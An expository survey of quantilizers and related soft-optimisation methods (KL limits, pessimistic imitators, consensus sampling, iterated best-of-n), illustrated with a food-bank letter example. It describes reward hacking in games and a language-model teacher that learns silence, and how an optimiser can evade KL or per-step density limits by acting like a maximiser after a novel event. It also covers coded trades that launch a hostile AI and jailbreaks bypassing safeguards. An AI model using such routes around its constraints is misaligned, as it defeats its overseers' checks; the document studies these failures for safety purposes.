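Which of these cases is realistic depends on how much the score ignores. MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Taylor worried about butterfly effects. Whether the food bank posts its letters on Tuesday or Wednesday very slightly changes who is on the road and who meets whom, and over decades such differences might add up to something enormous. Perhaps most ordinary actions are either very good or very bad in this way, and people can't tell which, so the two kinds cancel out.

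A quantilizer might select harmful letters and leave out the beneficial ones. Suppose half of all letters eventually do 100 points of harm and the other half do 100 points of good. The base policy's average effect is zero, but its average harm is 50 points if the good isn't subtracted. With q = 0.1, the limit on average harm is 500 points, which doesn't rule out any selection because no letter can do that much harm.

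This would matter only if the score were related to those distant effects. The director's predicted approval of a letter presumably has nothing to do with who will be on the road on Tuesday. The selected letters would then be as mixed as before, and their effects would still cancel. Taylor had in mind a superintelligent system, which might predict the distant effects of an action. If its score rewarded something those effects bring about, selection could favour the harmful half.

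For most limited tasks, it seems reasonable to treat the quantilizer's assumption as approximately true. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough. The people involved must also express everything important either in the score or in what they do, and selection must not make rare but very valuable actions even rarer. Finally, some fairly common actions must be clearly better than average, or it isn't worth departing from imitation. A food bank's letters may meet these conditions, but it's much harder to believe that a fully autonomous system with a broad goal would.

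### Three games

Carey tested the idea on modified versions of three simulated tasks. In each, the system's score differed from its true performance, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on the score alone learned to exploit the difference.

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line on the right as quickly as possible, but the score rewards it for being far to the right at each moment. The optimising agent parked on the right-hand hill and never finished. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward for as long as it can, but the score measures how far it leans forward. The optimising agent leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the score is the ordinary game score, and the designers are assumed to dislike one trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces there indefinitely. The optimising agent used the trick.

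The quantilizers learned from 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey ranked the recordings by score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy only those. The values of q ran from 0.5 down to 0.01, and a network trained on all the recordings served as the pure imitator.

Quantilizers had better true performance than the optimiser in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines is more positive than these results.

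The pattern also differs from what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the guarantee applies, because the bumper trick can only lower true performance below the score. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where the guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that among the human recordings, runs with more forward lean were better. The score was misleading only for the optimiser, which went far beyond anything a person had done.

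In Video Pinball, making q smaller didn't clearly raise even the score, so the experiment hardly tested whether selection on the score was safe. This may be partly because there was so little data. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games, very little to train a network on, while the top 1% in Hopper is 38 runs. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned only an approximation of the right rule, and the proofs don't account for either problem.

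### Choosing q

Even when D is known exactly, a quantilizer can fail in three ways that Armstrong described. The score may be so bad that every high-scoring action is harmful, in which case no value of q helps. If q is too large, the selected group is full of mediocre actions, and if it is too small, every action left in the group is harmful. In the table of letters, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would often send last year's letter with a new date, and one with q = 0.0001 would always send the false promise.

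Armstrong considered choosing among all actions whose scores come within some percentage of the maximum, however rare they are. This makes a mediocre choice less likely, but makes it more likely that every action in the group is harmful. He preferred to arrange the task so that a safe, high-scoring option certainly exists. For example, a system told to make one paperclip could have steel and simple machinery nearby, and its score could stop rising after the first paperclip. People can be fairly sure that the system could succeed harmlessly with that equipment. If one such plan exists, many similar ones probably do too, and a random draw from the high-scoring plans would probably produce one of them.

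A quantilizer could also get around its limit by building a system that has none. MIRI argued that a quantilizer is less likely to do this than a system that accepts any good enough result, since handing the job to a maximiser is a very effective way to get such a result but people rarely do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on theoretical problems in AI, objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. Both points seem right. If the food bank's staff would hand their work to an unrestricted maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000, but its limit wouldn't apply to anything the maximiser then did.

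If the score's average error is k and the designers can tolerate an average error of r after selection, they set q = k/r. With k = 0.1 and r = 1, the food bank would use q = 0.1. But *Embedded Agency* points out that it isn't clear how to estimate k or choose r. It also warns that each increase in r seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. As it raised r, the food bank would see better letters at q = 0.1 than at q = 0.5, and better ones again at q = 0.05, so it would have little reason to stop.

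Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, agreed that a cost limit is a poor way to choose q, because the designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He proposed measuring the reliability of the score instead. The designers test the scoring model on rated examples held back from training and use standard statistics to get an upper limit on its average error. They then choose the rule with the best worst-case result given that limit. If the limit is on the average distance between score and true quality, that rule is a quantilizer, as Taylor had already shown. If the limit is on how much probability the model gives to the truth, the best rule sometimes also leaves out the very highest scorers, because their estimates are too unreliable.

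We can therefore calculate q from evidence, but when errors are rare, the calculation needs a lot of it. Suppose the food bank's staff check 1,000 random letters and find that every score is accurate. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 letters in 1,000 have a serious scoring error. If one error can be as large as 1,000 points, the average error could still be as high as 3 points, and q = 1, which means no selection, has the best guarantee. The staff would need to check about 4,000 letters without finding an error before any selection had a better guarantee than imitation, and about 8,600 before q = 0.15 had the best guarantee.

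Gillen admitted that his method would limit what a system can do in a way that people will be tempted to bypass. A commenter made a different criticism, which also applies to Taylor's optimality proof. Almost any sensible way of holding a system close to a base policy is optimal against some imagined opponent, so this kind of optimality isn't much of a distinction. It matters more how closely the opponent resembles the mistakes designers expect. The quantilizer's opponent can put errors anywhere, which suits designers who know nothing about where the score goes wrong, but designers who know more could use a less cautious rule.

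*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar cap directly from records of harm. The method starts with a safe policy, whose rate of harm the user already accepts, and a new policy trained for better performance. Wherever the new policy makes an action more than β times as likely as the safe policy does, the method lowers it to β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is the safe policy when β is tiny and the unchanged new policy when β is very large.

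The user sets a limit on average harm. To find β, the method re-uses the safe policy's records. If the capped new policy would take some recorded action three times as often as the safe policy did, that record counts three times as much in the estimate of harm. The method raises β step by step from the safe end and stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. Choosing the highest β whose estimate is within the limit would favour values whose harm the records understate by chance, which is the winner's curse again. As a precaution, the estimate also includes one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome. Prinster and colleagues prove that average harm then stays within the user's limit, apart from a margin that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one record were different.

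In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. The share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% without the cap, but the cap kept it near the level the user had chosen. When the user allowed somewhat more than 60%, the capped system found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

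Such tolerances suit a low-stakes simulation, but a charity that wants to avoid fraud needs a far lower one. Because of the imaginary bad record, approving even the safe policy under a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 harmless records, and more as β rises. The guarantee is also an average over many requests, so it doesn't show that any particular action is safe, and it can fail if the requests change. Unlike Taylor's limit, it covers only the kind of harm someone has recorded. If the food bank never found out about a false promise, the letter containing it would go into the records as harmless.

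## What if the human is replaced by a learned imitation?

The quantilizer's limit on harm assumes that the base policy is known exactly. Nobody knows the exact odds that a person will write a given letter, so in practice candidates come from a model trained on examples of what people did. If that model writes harmful letters slightly more often than people do, selection can multiply both the excess and the harm people would have done anyway by 1/q.

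### Multiplying the error

Let H(a) be the probability that the person takes action a, and M(a) its probability under the learned model, which is now the base policy. The total variation distance between them, ε, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. It equals half the sum of the individual differences:

ε = ½ Σ |M(a) − H(a)|.

Suppose no action can cost more than C. At worst, the model has moved a probability of ε from harmless actions to the most harmful ones, which adds εC to the average cost. A quantilizer multiplies the model's average by at most 1/q, so

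average cost after selection ≤ (average human cost + εC)/q.

Suppose the food bank's staff would make the false promise in one letter in a million, ε is 0.0001 and q is 0.01. If each false promise counts as a harm of 1, the limit is (0.000001 + 0.0001)/0.01 = 0.0101, or about 1%. With a perfect imitation, it would be 0.01%. Imitation error accounts for 99% of the limit, so hiring staff who would never make the promise would lower it only from 1.01% to 1%.

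The system reaches this limit if the model's error consists entirely of writing letters with false promises, and those letters outscore all others. An error of the same size ε does no harm if it only changes how often letters open with "Dear friend".

The new formula also needs the maximum cost C. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about drawing candidates from a language model, objected that quantilizers have no guarantee if hidden costs are unbounded. This is true when the base policy is learned, because even a tiny error in its probabilities could make an action of any cost more likely. A finite average cost is enough if the base policy is known exactly.

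*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also describes what such errors might look like. As q shrinks, the system draws more heavily on the model's unlikely outputs, which include the work of an unusually good biologist but also that of a deceptive AI posing as one. Another reader replied that this trade-off probably matters less than unsafe training data, which raise the human term in the formula. Whether that term is larger than the imitation error depends on whom the model imitates. The imitation error may well be larger for a model of a careful charity's letters, but a model of everyone who writes on the internet starts from a much higher human harm rate.

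Imitation error matters most when people are predictable. If the staff would almost certainly send last year's letter with a new date, a very good model gives that letter nearly all its probability. Selection depends on differences among the candidates, and most of the differences that remain then come from the model's mistakes. Varying the imagined starting point might help, for example by predicting what a staff member would write after thinking of a random word, but the model would have to be accurate about those imagined cases too.

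### What training controls

A language model learns to imitate by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in human text. Its average penalty, the log loss, has two parts. One is the entropy of the human text, which measures how unpredictable people are even to a perfect model. The other is the KL divergence from the person to the model:

KL(H‖M) = Σ H(a) ln(H(a)/M(a)).

*A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) explains that developers can use the loss to compare two models on the same data, but can't calculate either model's KL divergence from it, because nobody knows the entropy.

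Each term in the sum is weighted by H(a), so training mainly penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people do. If the staff write some kind of letter once in 10,000 times and the model gives it zero probability, the penalty is infinite. If the model writes a kind of letter that the staff never would, also once in 10,000 times, the penalty is about 0.0001 nats, even if the letter is harmful.

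Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation:

ε ≤ √(KL/2).

Guaranteeing ε = 0.0001 this way requires a KL divergence of at most 2 × 0.0001² = 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats for the whole letter. That divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so a 400-token letter allows only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token on average.

The target from Pinsker's inequality is stricter than necessary for rare harms, because it also covers errors such as choosing one of two equally common greetings 50.01% of the time instead of 50%. A model that raises the rate of false promises from 1 in a million to 101 in a million must have a KL divergence of at least 0.000095 nats, so a smaller divergence would rule out such an increase. This new target is nearly 5,000 times looser, but still hopeless to verify. If the log loss typically varied by 10 nats from one letter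 to the next, it would take about ten billion letters to measure its average to within 0.0001 nats, and the entropy would still be unknown.

These figures also assume that the system will face the same situations as the people in the training data. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* points out that a system's own actions affect which situations it faces. A model that predicted the person's actions very accurately in old situations may predict them poorly in new ones.

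### Why an ideal imitator doesn't solve this

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning and penalise divergence from the base policy, which serves as the imitator. The penalty uses KL(Q‖M), where Q is the trained system and M is the imitator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether limiting this divergence also keeps Q close to the trusted person, H.

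A system trained to stay close to the imitator may not stay close to the human staff, because KL(Q‖H) can be large even when KL(Q‖M) and KL(H‖M) are both small. Suppose the staff (H) never make a certain false promise, the imitator (M) makes it once in 10,000 letters, and the trained system (Q) copies the imitator exactly. KL(Q‖M) is then zero and KL(H‖M) is about 0.0001, but KL(Q‖H) is infinite because the system sometimes does something the staff never do.

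Density ratios combine better because their bounds multiply. If selection makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, and the imitator makes any action at most r times as likely as the person does, then selection makes any action at most r/q times as likely as the person does. But training by log loss doesn't limit r.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer could run. It assigns a weight to every program that might describe the person's behaviour, with shorter programs weighted more at first, and updates the weights using the person's observed actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning.

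Take any score and any event that has never happened before, such as the first letter of a new decade. The theorem states that once the event happens, some policy gets as close as you like to the highest achievable expected score, while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the system's life, is at most

Δ = K(score) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. The target is the score the policy aims for, multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for searching and updating. Δ doesn't depend on how safe the person is or how long the system runs.

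To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair each program that describes the person with a slightly longer one. The longer program makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts that the person will start maximising the score. It needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. No amount of data from before the event can favour one program over the other, so when the event happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict maximising.

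The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a maximiser would. Because this bounds a density ratio, the result also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer with a density cap of 2^Δ or more can behave exactly like the maximiser.

A tighter density cap still gives some protection. Suppose Δ is only 20 bits, which is probably far too small, and that the imitator gives the maximiser's behaviour a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to about 0.01%. A system under the corresponding KL limit of 4.6 nats could follow the maximiser about 38% of the time.

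More training data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, so K(event) grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this, they compare the simplest unprecedented event of your past month with the simplest one of your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets. The system can also imitate the base policy, which adds no KL divergence, until something new happens, and then use its whole KL allowance for maximising.

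How bad this is depends on what maximising leads to. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with systems that would have to escape human control to get near-perfect reward. A letter-writing system that can only choose words may have no way to escape. The theorem also doesn't show that plain imitation is dangerous, because an imitator that simply samples may almost never act as the maximiser would. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, but the imitation they defend has no optimisation on top.

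Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, even with a perfect imitation of the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the expected score. With a limit of 1%, the system could give a 1% chance to a terrible action that the person would never take. KL limits and density caps both prevent this, since an action with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability. Total variation is still useful for measuring how good an imitation is.

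### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. A system based on Mixtral wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. Another model rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the system's reward was the sum of these ratings. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

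The researchers first tried the usual penalty on each token's divergence. A low penalty stopped constraining the system once it had found a high-scoring strategy, and a high penalty kept it from learning anything. They then built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10 nats, but they discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

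With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply got a neutral rating of 0.5. The system used much of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used little, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a simple pattern continuing. The system also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't bring about complete silence, but it used almost its whole budget trying, with moderate success.

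A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent when a student makes remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they're right, the system was further from the people in the training data than from the model that imitates them. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

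GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teaching over that of the 20-nat systems 88.7% of the time, and over that of the 10-nat systems 84.7% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget didn't make the silences rarer, and made them more frequent with 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

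The experiment confirms that optimisation can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with relatively little KL divergence. The theorem also relies on high-scoring behaviour being simple because it scores highly, which the experiment doesn't confirm. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is also far from catastrophic. The experiment tested only KL budgets, and these were large for a quantilizer, which would need q of about 1 in 22,000 to use 10 nats and about 1 in 485 million to use 20.

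### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced this design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) because they wanted an imitator that could learn while acting in a world where it can't undo its mistakes.

The imitator keeps a set of leading models of the person. It ranks the models by their current weight and includes each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. When the models assign different probabilities, these lowest values add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

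Suppose the set contains two models of the food bank's staff. One gives a 60% chance to the plain appeal, 40% to the list of what gifts buy and 0% to the false promise. The other gives them 50%, 49% and 1%. The pessimistic imitator sends the plain appeal 50% of the time and the list 40% of the time, never chooses the false promise itself, and asks a staff member the other 10% of the time. An equally weighted average of the two models would make the false promise about once in 200 letters.

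If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives any action more probability than the person does. Programs that predict sudden maximising may be in the set too, but they can no longer add probability to anything. Any policy within a given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same limit of the person. The inequality holds for each action separately, so it also works for density caps:

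Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q.

This restores the original limit on a quantilizer's harm, without an added term for imitation error. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Asking for help takes up the person's time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time steps, has a finite expected value. Requests for help therefore become rarer over time, though they may never stop.

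In a small simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. The employee it imitated specified four features for each request, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests. The simulated clients would quit if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none quit.

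The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this. If all the models start with equal weight, it guarantees only that the total of the cubes in this simulation is below about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit is so loose because it grows with the cube of 1/α, and α has to be small. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most α divided by that model's starting weight, so α should be a few orders of magnitude below this weight. Designers can only estimate the starting weight. Starting with a long run of human examples can help by raising the true model's weight before the imitator takes over.

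There are two larger obstacles. The true model has to be among those the imitator considers, and this is unlikely to hold exactly for a real person. Also, nobody knows how to run a good approximation at the scale of a modern language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities.

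*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the scoring model pessimistic by training it to avoid overestimates. It reports that a language model trained on the pessimistic score did better without a KL limit than with one, even though it moved far from its base policy. With an ordinary score, removing the limit made the results much worse. A pessimistic scoring model reduces the need for an accurate imitation, but the system then depends on that model to give low scores to every harmful action that selection might find.

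### Several models that must agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a group of models that can run in practice. Their method only needs to sample from each model and calculate the probability each one gives to any output. They assume that at least s of the k models are safe, but don't have to know which.

In each round, the method picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it. It averages the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to this output, divides by the average of all k probabilities, and accepts the output with probability equal to this ratio. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

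Suppose two of three models make the false promise once in a million letters and the third makes it once in ten. The promise comes up in about one draw in 30, and the method then accepts it only about 3 times in 100,000, so the chance of sending it is about one in a million per round, the same as for the safe models. In general, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any kind of harm, including harms that nobody could detect by reading the output.

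More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a higher limit on risk. If two safe models out of three share at least 20% of their probability, the method abstains after R rounds with probability at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, which allows up to 44 times the safe models' risk. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 then chose among the accepted outputs, the limit would be 4,400 times the safe models' risk, or 0.44% if that risk is one in a million.

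Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources used the same image model and so agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree very little on long texts. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement where the possible answers are restricted, as with yes-or-no questions or chemical formulas.

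The method can't remove an error that most of the models share. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, because the same prompt often works on many models. Imitators trained on the same twenty years of letters could easily make the same mistake in a situation the letters don't cover.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for letting a hostile model make a safe answer less likely to pass by giving it a very low probability. Its own version never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected candidates, chosen by a rule that reduces the influence of hostile models. The proof treats the risk from this last step as negligible because the step becomes very rare as the number of rounds grows, but that takes many rounds when the models hardly agree. If each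 round has a 0.1% chance of accepting anything, a 100-round run still reaches the last step about 90% of the time, and then sends a letter that the original method would have withheld.

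## What if selection is repeated?

The limits so far cover a single choice. But a food bank sends many letters, and developers often train a model on its own best outputs and then select again. Even if each selection is mild, the result can be far from anything a person would do, because the multipliers compound.

### Two games

Taylor showed this with a pair of identical games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base policy picks every number with equal probability. With q = 1/8, a quantilizer that handles the games separately plays a random number between 0.875 and 1 in each. One that treats the two moves as a single action picks at random from the top eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

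Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base policy causes harm once in 64 tries. The separate quantilizer causes it every time, so it multiplies the harm by 64. The joint quantilizer causes it once in 8 tries, so it multiplies the harm by 8, the most that the one-shot limit allows.

The separate quantilizer also scores higher, averaging a total of 1.875 against 1.667, but only because it selects more strongly overall. To stay within a factor of 8 across both games, it would need a q of about 0.354 in each, which would lower its average total to 1.646.

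The same multiplication applies to longer sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. If selection makes no step more than 1/q times likelier, then no sequence of T steps becomes more than

(1/q)^T

times likelier. If the food bank writes to a donor every month with q = 0.1, the cap for one letter is 10, and the cap for the year's correspondence is a trillion. Holding the whole year to a factor of 100 would require q = 0.68 each month, which discards only about the worst third of the letters.

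### Trades that spell out a program

Compounding matters much less if each letter does separate harm. Each letter's expected harm then grows at most tenfold, and so does the expected total for the year. Taylor warned that assuming harms add up this way can be dangerous, and gave an example.

Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google stock, and its base policy is to flip a fair coin. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If the AI times its sales to match the code of a hostile AI, the other computer will launch that AI.

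No single trade looks unusual. The base policy would have made each one half the time, so the trading AI has at most doubled that trade's probability. If the total harm were the sum of the harms from each trade, the AI would be at most twice as harmful as a coin. But a coin would produce that exact file with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000.

A quantilizer that chose each trade separately wouldn't do this, as Taylor noted, because nothing in its ranking would favour the pattern. But a system that planned the whole sequence would also be acceptable under the additive assumption. The food bank could have a milder version of this problem. Twelve letters, each slightly more urgent than the last, might convince a donor that the charity is about to close, although no letter says so and a staff member might have written any one of them.

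Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption would permit ordinary step-by-step selection while forbidding the coded trades.

### Limiting where the system spends its time

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizers to a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the world is in one of a fixed number of states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a known reward and may also have a hidden penalty. The designers know how the world responds to actions and that the average penalty is at most 1 under a trusted reference policy. Harm still adds up over time, but it depends on which states the system reaches, and reaching a state may take several actions.

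The worst case is that the whole penalty lies on whichever state the system visits most disproportionately. Kosoy's "quantilal" policy therefore maximises

average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in a state to the reference policy's time there).

The number η is the amount of reward the designers would give up to avoid one unit of penalty. Suppose the charity is under investigation 1% of the time when the staff write its letters. If the quantilal policy's largest ratio is 5, the charity is under investigation at most 5% of the time. The ratio is not raised to the power T, so this bound holds however many letters go out.

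Kosoy proved that the policy needs to depend only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if the weight on future moments shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The policy may have to choose actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. Linear programming can find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, because the average reward and the limits on time are both linear in the share of time spent on each action in each state. Finding it is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

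The difficulty is the number of states. To cover the stock-trading case, each state would have to record the file so far, which would require more than 2^1,000,000 states. The hostile program would then be a state that the coin almost never reaches, and the policy would avoid it. If the states recorded only the share price, the calculation would be easy but would leave out the harm.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gets around compounding by selecting only once. Its agent moves among N states, of which at most m display a false reward. In the simplest case the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are common: for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent explores everything, picks a random state whose displayed reward is at least δ, and stays there for good. At least (1 − δ)N states pass this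 bar and at most m of them are corrupt, so

average true reward ≥ δ × [1 − m/((1 − δ)N)].

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, δ is about 0.97, and the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

In most real tasks, an agent can't earn its reward by staying in one state. Picking at random among high-scoring policies doesn't help in these tasks, because many different policies may all get their reward by passing through the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent picks only among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, and favours those that get it from many states. To do this, it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, which is infeasible in practice.

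The simple agent did well in a small test. On a grid of 25 tiles, one tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and four were worth 0.9. After a million steps, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilising agent with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs, as you'd expect from an agent that commits to one random tile. With a single good tile it averaged only 0.05, although choosing between that tile and the corrupt one with equal probability should give about 0.45.

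### Training on the winners

Selection also repeats when developers use its results as training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers generate several answers to each of a set of prompts, rank the answers with a scoring model, and train the original model to imitate the top ones. The new model can then produce such answers in a single draw. If developers use it as the base policy for another round, the candidates imitate the answers the scoring model ranked highest in the previous round rather than the staff.

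Best-of-n can return a given letter only if that letter is among the n draws, so it makes the letter at most n times likelier. If the new model imitates the winners exactly, a second round multiplies the cap by n again. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that the result is the same as a single, much larger selection. Each draw in the second round is already the best of n letters, so the best of n such draws is the best of n² letters from the original model. After k rounds the cap is

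n^k.

Five rounds at n = 10 therefore allow a density ratio of up to 100,000. In the one-in-10,000 example, the chance of selecting the false promise rises from 0.1% in the first round to 63% in the fourth and 99.995% in the fifth, even though no one draws more than ten letters at a time. The KL divergence looks less alarming because, by the formula in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), it is at most ln(100,000) − 1, or about 10.5 nats.

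In practice, imitation introduces errors, and later rounds multiply those too. If the first retraining makes some harmful letter slightly more common, four more selections at n = 10 can make that excess 10,000 times larger.

Sessa and colleagues see the compounding as an advantage because developers can reach the effect of a very large n without making that many draws. In their test on summarising news articles, training a model to match best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped raising the score, while repeated rounds at n = 2 or n = 4 kept raising it. For any given KL divergence, the repeated version scored about the same as the one-off version, so repetition took the model further along the same curve. Google used a variant with n = 2 to train several of its open Gemma models. Developers don't have to choose the total n in advance, which is convenient, but the cap keeps rising until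 someone stops the training. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimisation.

Some loops don't compound because their filter compares each output with a fixed standard. In self-taught reasoning, a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and developers train it on those that reach the right answer. If a fifth of the solutions to a problem reach it, perfect training makes each of them five times more likely. A second round on that problem changes nothing, since every solution now passes. Best-of-n has no such stopping point because it compares candidates with each other, and some always outscore the rest.

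*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) avoids compounding across rounds in another way. The method estimates the value of each action in a fixed set of recordings. With the filter at 90%, it keeps an action only if its estimated value is higher than that of about 90% of the actions the recorded policy would take in the same situation, then trains a new policy to imitate the actions it kept. This is a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at every step. Later rounds can revise the value estimates, but they always filter the original recordings against the original policy, so in theory no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was under that policy, though this limit still compounds over a sequence of actions. In a simulated walking task, one round raised the score from 68.6 for plain imitation to 83.7. A stricter filter leaves less data to learn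 from, and the best setting in a smaller test depended on how much data there was.

Developers can also keep mixing in original data. Let s be the share of selected outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original model. If no output is more than M times as likely as it was originally, then after another perfect round none is more than (1 − s) + snM times as likely. When sn is below 1, this never exceeds

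(1 − s)/(1 − sn),

however many rounds follow. With n = 10 and s = 5%, the limit is 1.9. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove the matching limit on KL divergence, which is the logarithm of this number. It costs most of the gain, since 95% of the data pulls the model back to where it started.

Ferbach and colleagues are concerned that selection can be repeated without anyone planning it. Image generators often show users four pictures and let them pick one, and the picks end up in public datasets that train later models. They prove that if a model trains only on picks like these, its average reward rises towards the highest level the original model could reach, and the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. They also ran ten rounds of this process with small images of ten kinds of object.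 When the reward was a classifier's confidence in whatever label it chose, some kinds of object gradually crowded out others. Mixing in real images kept the kinds roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose.

### Quality and variety over several rounds

The proofs about rising reward concern the score used for selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens to the true reward, the one users care about, when some of the picks are hostile. The true reward keeps rising as long as it is positively correlated with the selection score among the model's current outputs. If the correlation turns negative, the true reward can oscillate or move away from its maximum. Because each round changes the outputs, a score that tracks the true reward in the first round may stop tracking it in later rounds.

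Fresh ratings can correct for this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning on a small language model. A large scoring model stood in for human raters, and smaller models were trained to predict its ratings. Each round began with new ratings of the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions. After a single round, true quality collapsed once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, this collapse no longer occurred, and the gap between predicted and true ratings had narrowed. The best results came from keeping all the earlier ratings and restarting from the original model each round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

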